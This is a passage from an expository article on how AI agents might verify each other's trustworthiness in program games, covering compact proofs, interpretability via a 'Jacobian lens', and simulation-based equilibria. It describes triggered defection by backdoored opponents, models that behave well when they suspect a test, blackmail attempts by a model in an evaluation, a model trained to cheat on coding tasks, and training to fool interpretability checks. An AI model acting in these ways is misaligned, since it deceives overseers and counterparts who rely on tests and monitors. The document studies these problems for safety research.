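The shorter proofs guarantee fewer of the networks' correct answers, although the networks themselves are no less accurate. In the last row, the proof bounds two quantities separately even though both depend on the same number, so it allows that number to have two values at once. Interval analysis of the two-neuron network had the same flaw.

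The cubic proof saves more computation on larger problems. If the researchers' formulas hold, trying every sequence of ten numbers would take about 2 × 10^25 operations, while the cubic proof would take about 200 million.

All these guarantees are averages over equally likely inputs, so they are less useful against an opponent whose owner chooses the input. An opponent that cooperates on all but one of 16.8 million inputs would satisfy a guarantee of 99.9999% cooperation, and its owner could send the one input on which it doesn't cooperate.

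### Incomplete explanations

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied the same test to networks that take two ways of rearranging five objects and work out the result of doing one after the other. Two earlier papers by other researchers had given conflicting explanations of how such networks do this. One of those papers, *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), warned that it is incredibly difficult to be confident about one's conclusions even in such a simple setting.

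Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation and used it to build an idealised version of each network. A single run is enough to check the idealised network on all 14,400 inputs because of the network's symmetry. They then calculated how far the real network's outputs could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the idealised network scores the right answer above every other answer by more than that difference, the real network must also be right.

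On 100 trained networks, this took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and almost nothing for about half. Many of the networks where it failed don't work the way the explanation describes. The explanation in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* gave no guarantee for any network. That paper had supported its explanation with the usual kind of test, which changes parts of a network and observes the effect. When Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on a network that the explanation couldn't fit, the results still supported it.

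*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) found a similar gap in one of the field's standard examples, networks that add numbers the way hours add on a clock. Researchers had described the networks' algorithm in terms people could follow, but had treated one layer as a black box.

Compact proofs expose such gaps because a false explanation can't raise the guarantee. Wu and colleagues require their checker to give a valid lower bound whatever explanation it receives. An opponent's developer could therefore supply an explanation along with the weights, as in proof-carrying code, and the reader wouldn't have to trust the explanation.

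### Assuming that errors are unrelated

The guarantees weaken mainly because of small errors that no explanation covers. Suppose a network's output contains 100 errors, each +0.01 or −0.01, and the network gives the right answer unless they add up to 0.5 or more. A proof has to allow for all 100 being positive, for a total of 1, so it can't guarantee the answer. If the signs are independent and equally likely, though, the chance that the total reaches 0.5 is less than one in three million.

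Gross and colleagues met this problem with the matrix that determines attention. A very simple approximation of this matrix is accurate, because its main component is about 600 times as large as the next. But when they approximated the matrices it is built from and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, and suggest relaxing the worst-case assumption.

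The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded their project, has been developing a way to do this. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu propose *heuristic arguments*, in which one assumes that quantities are unrelated until somebody points out a connection, then revises the estimate. A reader using such an argument would accept the one-in-three-million figure above. The figure could be badly wrong if the network's author had arranged for all 100 errors to be positive on one particular input, and the reader would not know until it found the connection.

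ARC has also studied how to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to appear in random samples. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compares two approaches on small transformers. One searches for inputs that produce the output, then corrects the estimate for having searched. The other fits a formula to the network's internal values and extrapolates to extreme cases. On one transformer, the average error, which depends on the ratio between the estimated and true probabilities, was 2.2 for the best search method, 3.8 for the best extrapolation method and 6.5 for a constant guess.

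Both approaches have trouble with the rarest outputs. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), the search often finds no input, so its estimate is zero. Extrapolation tends to overestimate, because the internal values include more extreme cases than the formula allows for. The paper also describes breaking a rare event into a series of more likely ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event could be six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance once the previous step has happened.

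In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperating reader would lose little to an opponent that defected at random once in a million games, since it loses only 3 points each time. A defection that the opponent's owner can trigger is more dangerous. If only one of TangledBot's 2^600 possible messages makes it defect, a perfect estimator would put the probability of defection at almost zero for a random message, but the owner knows which message to send and can make it defect.

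### Finding mechanisms in larger networks

Researchers call the part of a network that does a particular computation a *circuit*. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham study how hard it is to find circuits in multilayer perceptrons, the plain layered networks that most verifiers can handle. They prove that many versions of the problem are intractable, and that some remain intractable even if an approximate answer is enough.

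One such task is to find the smallest set of neurons that produces the same output as the whole network. Testing one set on one input is easy, but a network of 300 neurons has about 2 × 10^90 possible sets. If the set has to match the network's output on every input, testing even one set can be hard.

These results assume that NP-complete problems can't be solved quickly, and they concern the worst case over all networks. They don't show that circuits in ordinary trained networks are hard to find, though an adversary could look for a network in which they are. Adolfi and colleagues also prove that some less demanding tasks are tractable. One of these may be enough for a reader, since it doesn't need the smallest circuit.

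*Circuit tracing*, a method from 2025, explains how a large language model responds to one prompt at a time. It replaces parts of the model with an approximation made of *features*. Few features are active at once, and many match a recognisable concept. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes the result as a graph of how strongly the input, the active features and the output affect each other. The method's developers reported that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they highlighted were successes.

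Suppose a reader traces why an opponent returned C on a test message, and the graph shows that a feature for "this is a test" contributed to the choice. This would be a strong warning that the opponent may be like Sleeper, which the reader couldn't have learned from the answer alone. But not finding such a feature would prove little, because the graph describes an approximation. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) also notes that the method freezes attention, so the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to one part of the message instead of another. And the graph applies to only one prompt, where the reader can find out what the model does by running it.

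### Words that a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Anthropic published a method that needs no separate graph for each prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. For each layer of a model, the researchers calculated how a small change in the layer's internal state affects the words the model produces immediately or later, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. Given a new internal state, the lens ranks the words that the state makes the model more likely to say. These words often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

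When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider". Replacing the model's internal direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

One of their examples is close to a program game. They showed the model a series of past choices between A and B that ended in A, told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked for its next choice. Before the model answered, the lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad case. Swapping the directions for these words between the two cases reversed both choices. A reader could have predicted the choice from the lens, but it could also have learned the choice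 by letting the model produce one more token.

The lens is more useful when the model might act differently outside a test. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. As the model read them, the lens showed "leverage" and "threatening", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. The researchers then removed the directions for about 30 words such as "fake" and "simulation". The share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

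A reader with access to the weights could do the same with an opponent that cooperates in every test. This partly solves the problem of Sleeper, but only if the network represents "this is a test" in a form that the lens can find. A network that just recognised 1,000 memorised inputs might have no such representation.

The researchers also examined a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words like "secretly" and "fraud", which were almost absent in a normal model. They suggest using the lens to screen for such training. But many of these words had already appeared after the first stage of training, when the model had read documents about cheating but had not yet been rewarded for it. A reader using the lens might therefore refuse to deal with a harmless model that had only read a lot about fraud.

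The lens also misses some of what a model does. The model could break lines of text at the right width while the lens showed no numbers at all. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo as an author in the passage's language but still continued the passage in Spanish. They acknowledge that a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour might bypass the lens in the same way, and they can't yet predict which tasks will bypass it. Defecting on a certain phrase could plausibly become such a behaviour for an opponent that has done it in millions of training games.

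Even when the relevant words appear, they may be ambiguous, because the lens lists words without showing how they are connected. A list containing "defect" and "opponent" could reflect a plan to defect against the opponent or a prediction that the opponent will defect.

### Opponents trained to look honest

A model can also keep a word active that is unrelated to what it writes. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "orange". An opponent's author might train it so that the lens shows "honest" and "cooperate" while it chooses D.

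Another of their experiments suggests this may be harder than it sounds. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when interrupted during a task. In tasks without interruptions, words like "ethical" then became more common in the lens, and the model's score for dishonesty fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for those words raised the score to 0.22. So planting honest words may make a model more honest. But they weren't trying to separate the words from the behaviour, and a hostile author could train for both honest words and defection.

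How much this matters depends on whether the reader wants a guarantee from interpretability or only evidence. Wu and colleagues hold that rigorous knowledge of a network's mechanism should yield a guarantee about its performance. A hostile author can't fake such a guarantee, but it can build a network for which the reader never gets one. A reader that wants only evidence can learn something about much larger networks, but the author can tamper with that evidence.

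For example, suppose a quarter of opponents are willing cooperators, who do whatever the reader does, and the rest always defect. Cooperating with everyone would earn an average of −0.25 per game, so the reader should defect and get 0. Now suppose 80% of the defectors and 10% of the willing cooperators trigger an alarm in a lens. Of 1,000 opponents, 225 cooperators and 150 defectors trigger no alarm, and the reader can earn an average of 0.8 per game by cooperating with them. If the defectors learn to trigger alarms as rarely as the cooperators do, 675 defectors pass, the average falls back to −0.25, and the lens no longer helps.

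Unlike a sound proof checker, a published interpretability tool helps defectors as well as cooperators, because a developer can train a defecting network until the tool no longer flags it. A secret tool would be harder to fool, but cooperators would have no way to find out whether they pass.

### What a reader would need to act on

To decide whether to cooperate, the reader needs to estimate how likely the opponent is to cooperate. A rough estimate can be enough, as in the model of Duclaux and colleagues, if no defector can produce the same signal as a cooperator. The estimate therefore has to hold for any input the owner might choose, even when the opponent's author knows the reader's method.

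A compact proof can meet both requirements if it covers every input the owner could send. But the transformers that Gross and colleagues studied are about 50 million times smaller than Llama 4 Maverick, and people had to work out the mechanism first. The J-lens already works on large commercial models and takes few resources to apply, but it produces words instead of probabilities. To turn the words into an estimate, a reader would need the opponent's weights and records of what many similar opponents did after similar readings.

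A developer who wants an agent to be readable could avoid much of this difficulty by having a separate network with a few thousand weights decide whether to cooperate. If that network were as simple as the ones Gross and colleagues studied, a computer could check a proof about it in well under a second. The small network would need its inputs in a fixed format, though, because a large language model that summarised the situation for it could change the decision by changing the summary.

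## Running an opponent instead of reading it

A reader that can neither prove anything about an opponent's network nor interpret it may still be able to run it. The reader gives the opponent the input that it would receive in the game and sees what it returns. The simplest program of this kind copies the result:

```
CopyBot(opponent's code):
    run the opponent on my own code
    return whatever it returned
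```

CopyBot defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot. An opponent gets 2 by cooperating with CopyBot and 0 by defecting, so it should cooperate. But when two CopyBots meet, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so no run ever returns an action. If a program that never answers counts as a defector, both get 0. A time limit doesn't help, because the run that reaches the limit counts as a defection and every run above it copies that.

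### Cooperating at random

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, repairs CopyBot by adding a small probability ε of cooperating without looking. His program is called the ε-grounded FairBot, or GroundedFairBot here:

```
GroundedFairBot(opponent's code):
    with probability ε:
        return C
    otherwise:
        run the opponent on my own code
        return whatever it returned
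```

When two GroundedFairBots meet, each run has a probability ε of ending the chain, so with probability 1 some run eventually ends it. That run returns C, and every run above it copies the C, so both programs always cooperate. Only one of the two programs needs the random step, so GroundedFairBot also cooperates with CopyBot.

To see whether this is an equilibrium, suppose the opponent cooperates with probability p, both in the simulation and in the real game. GroundedFairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. On the payoffs used here, a player gains 3 if the other cooperates and loses 1 by cooperating, so the opponent earns

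3(ε + (1 − ε)p) − p = 3ε + p(2 − 3ε).

If ε is below 2/3, the opponent's payoff rises with p, so it does best by always cooperating. At exactly 2/3, it earns the same whatever it does. A pair of GroundedFairBots is therefore a program equilibrium for any ε above 0 and up to 2/3.

A chain contains 1/ε runs on average, counting the one in the real game. A larger ε makes the chain shorter but gives more away to defectors:

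| ε | Average runs in a chain | Reader's average payoff against DefectBot | Opponent's loss from always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | −0.01 | 1.97 |
| 0.1 | 10 | −0.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2/3 | 1.5 | −0.67 | 0 |

At ε = 0.1, about one chain in a hundred has more than 44 runs. On AXRP, Oesterheld agreed that most of this back-and-forth is wasted work. He suggested that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and skip to the result.

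The program resembles tit-for-tat, except that the rounds are simulated and only the last one counts. Oesterheld shows how to convert other repeated-game strategies into programs in the same way, if they depend only on the opponent's previous move.

GroundedFairBot can also cooperate with agents that search for proofs. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, it and DUPOC cooperate with each other. GroundedFairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot by chance, so it and PrudentBot cooperate only if PrudentBot is changed slightly to accept a proof that its opponent *probably* defects against DefectBot.

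### What happens to undecidability

GroundedFairBot runs its opponent instead of deciding in advance whether the opponent cooperates, so Rice's theorem doesn't stop it from working. If the opponent runs forever, GroundedFairBot usually does too, and both count as defectors.

ContraryBot does GroundedFairBot little harm either. Suppose ContraryBot runs GroundedFairBot on ContraryBot's own code and does the opposite of what it returns. If GroundedFairBot cooperates with probability c, ContraryBot cooperates with probability 1 − c, so c = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − c), which gives c = 1/(2 − ε). At ε = 0.1, GroundedFairBot cooperates 53% of the time and ContraryBot 47%. The simulated action matches the real one only about half the time, so it is useless as a prediction. But ContraryBot earns only 1.11 on average and would have earned 2 by always cooperating, so GroundedFairBot gives its opponents a reason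 to cooperate even when it can't predict them.

Like FairBot, GroundedFairBot fails to exploit CooperateBot. To exploit it, GroundedFairBot would need a second simulation to determine what the opponent would do if GroundedFairBot defected, and running more than one simulation at a time causes problems.

### Three or more players

With three players, the obvious extension is for each program to simulate both of the others with probability 1 − ε. Each run then starts an average of 2 − 2ε new runs. At ε = 0.1 that is 1.8, so the tenth level of simulation contains about 357 runs on average. The chance that the simulation ever stops is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is one in nine for this ε. Raising ε above one half fixes this, but then the programs usually cooperate without simulating anyone.

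Sometimes one simulation is enough. In a three-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each program can pick one of the others at random, simulate it, and copy its move. This approach fails in games where the players have to punish one particular defector. If a program sees player 2 defect in a simulation, it can't tell whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer solve the problem in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* by giving all players the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. If the first number is below ε, each program acts at once. Otherwise, it simulates every player, including itself, on copies of the list with numbers removed from the start. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. The real programs read 0.62 and start simulations on the list from 0.35 on and on the list from 0.04 on. Every program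 that receives the list from 0.04 on acts without simulating further, so all branches of the simulation end at that number.

The tree can still be enormous. With three players and 20 numbers before the first one below ε, each real program would start about a trillion runs. Nearly all of these runs are repeats, because there are only three programs and 20 shortened lists, so a program that stores its results needs only 60 runs. Cooper and colleagues prove that the average running time is finite with storage, but infinite without it when ε is small.

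With a shared list, simulation can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on them. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) proves a similar result for players who can jointly simulate their own interaction, where the simulated players may also run a joint simulation. Such joint simulation is strategically equivalent to playing the game repeatedly.

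The players have to agree on the list and how to use it. Daniel Filan pointed out on AXRP that the world has many public sources of random numbers and that it isn't obvious which one everybody would choose. Oesterheld replied that the programs still halt if their values of ε differ slightly, but accepted that this need for coordination is a drawback the two-player version doesn't have.

### Three pirates without a shared list

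If each program has only its own private list, the simulations still halt, but the players no longer see the same simulated history. Cooper and colleagues show the problem this causes with a game about three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone takes 14 and leaves the others nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. One lawyer can't stop a defector, but if two pirates each hire one, everybody gets 9 whatever the third does.

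Suppose the first pirate uses a private random number to defect in three-quarters of games. The other two each simulate her separately, with different random numbers, and see her defect in about three-quarters of their simulations. If each hires a lawyer whenever she defects in the simulation, both hire one in only nine-sixteenths of games, and she is no more likely to really defect in those games than in others. She earns 10.75 on average, more than the 10 she would get by cooperating. If they responded by defecting instead, she would still earn about 10.66.

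Cooper and colleagues prove that without a shared list, no programs of this general kind can sustain full cooperation among the pirates. Three CliqueBots could, because any change to one pirate's text would make the other two hire lawyers. So comparing texts, though fragile, can sustain cooperation in a case where running the other programs without a shared list can't.

### Running a neural network

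An agent can simulate a neural network in the same way as any other program. Cooper and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer simulation to proofs, which may be impossible to find for a large network. The computation required depends on the opponent. A language model that reads GroundedFairBot's few lines and then answers starts no simulations, so GroundedFairBot runs it at most once. If both agents simulate, the chain of simulations takes ten runs on average at ε = 0.1. That is still far less computation than one of FlashProve's proofs, which takes at least 72 times as much as the run it covers.

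The method would also do well in the mixed populations considered earlier. If 40% of opponents do whatever the reader does and the rest always defect, GroundedFairBot earns 0.74 on average at ε = 0.1, compared with 0.63 for a reader as accurate as o4-mini and 0.38 for one with UAutomizer's success rate.

An opponent can be written to run slowly, like the program that stalled for nine seconds in the 2013 LessWrong tournament. An agent with a deadline has to treat such a program as a defector, so it will lose out on some programs that are slow but would have cooperated.

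### When only one side can simulate

Agents often won't have equal access to each other. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. In its main example, Alice is considering letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the AI cooperates, she and Bobble make $25,000 each, but if it defects, Bobble takes her savings and the profit. Without simulation, Alice expects the AI to defect, so she keeps her savings out of its hands.

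Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and learn what it will do. If she always paid, Bobble would always cooperate. She could then save the fee by trusting it blindly, but that would give Bobble a reason to defect. In the equilibrium where they do business, she simulates five times out of six and Bobble defects 7% of the time. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000. There is still an equilibrium in which she walks away.

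If a simulation cost only $1,000, Alice would still simulate five times out of six, but Bobble's rate of defection would fall to 1%. She has to simulate just often enough that Bobble gains nothing by defecting, and how often that is depends on what Bobble could steal, not on the price of a simulation.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that when distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation that takes few resources creates an equilibrium that is better for both players. In other games, simulation can leave both players worse off. Suppose two people could start a profitable business, and one of them would then protect their share with a password. If the other can simulate that person, they can learn the password and steal the money, so the business never starts. An AI agent that knows the highest price its owner would pay has a similar reason not to let anyone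 run it.

### Getting the right program and the right input

An agent needs a copy of its opponent, or at least a way to run it, but doesn't need to see the weights. A third party, or an isolated environment of the kind used for attestation, could run both agents and reveal only their actions. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the other side might supply fake code, or change the code after sharing it. Attestation can rule out both to the extent that the agent trusts the hardware.

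The simulated opponent must also receive the same input as the real one. In a program game it does, because the only input is the reader's code. But TangledBot defects when its owner sends the right message. The reader doesn't have this message when it runs the simulation, so TangledBot cooperates there and can defect in the game. An agent that looks up prices, reads its email or remembers past deals has many such inputs, and the reader would have to reproduce all of them.

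### Telling a simulation from the real game

The method also fails if the opponent can tell when it is being simulated, because it can then cooperate in the simulation and defect in the game. It would get a payoff of 3, and its deviation would be undetectable in Duclaux and colleagues' sense.

The opponent can profit even if it is bad at telling real games from simulations. At ε = 0.1, it gains 1 point by defecting in the real game. It loses 2.7 points on average by defecting in the simulation, because the reader copies the defection nine times out of ten and the opponent loses 3 points each time. So it profits from defecting whenever it notices a detail that is more than 2.7 times as common in real games as in simulations. A detail that appears in 3% of real games and 1% of simulations is enough, though the profit is tiny. The opponent could look for such details in the time on the computer's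 clock, the speed of a network connection, or whether an account balance looks made up.

Language models can suspect that they are being tested. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually said that it was in a test, and it attempted blackmail only after the researchers suppressed its internal representations of words like "fake". A reader that relied on the original runs would have judged the model safer than it was with those representations suppressed. But this doesn't show that the model can tell tests from reality, because the experiment included no real cases for comparison. If the model suspected a test in every situation, it would behave as well in real cases as in tests, and the original runs would not mislead the reader.

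The reader could suppress those representations in its own simulations too. The network it ran would then differ from the one it will face, so the result might be wrong in the other direction.

Kovařík and colleagues expect the problem to get harder as situations become more complicated and agents more capable. One way to reduce it is to make the real game look like a simulation. A referee could run the opponent in a sealed environment every time, with the same clock and inputs, and carry out its action only after the run ends. The opponent would then see nothing that reveals whether its action will be carried out. This suits a single decision, such as whether to accept a contract, but not an agent that spends three weeks negotiating with suppliers. The suppliers' replies are part of that agent's input, so the reader would have to invent three weeks of convincing emails to simulate it.
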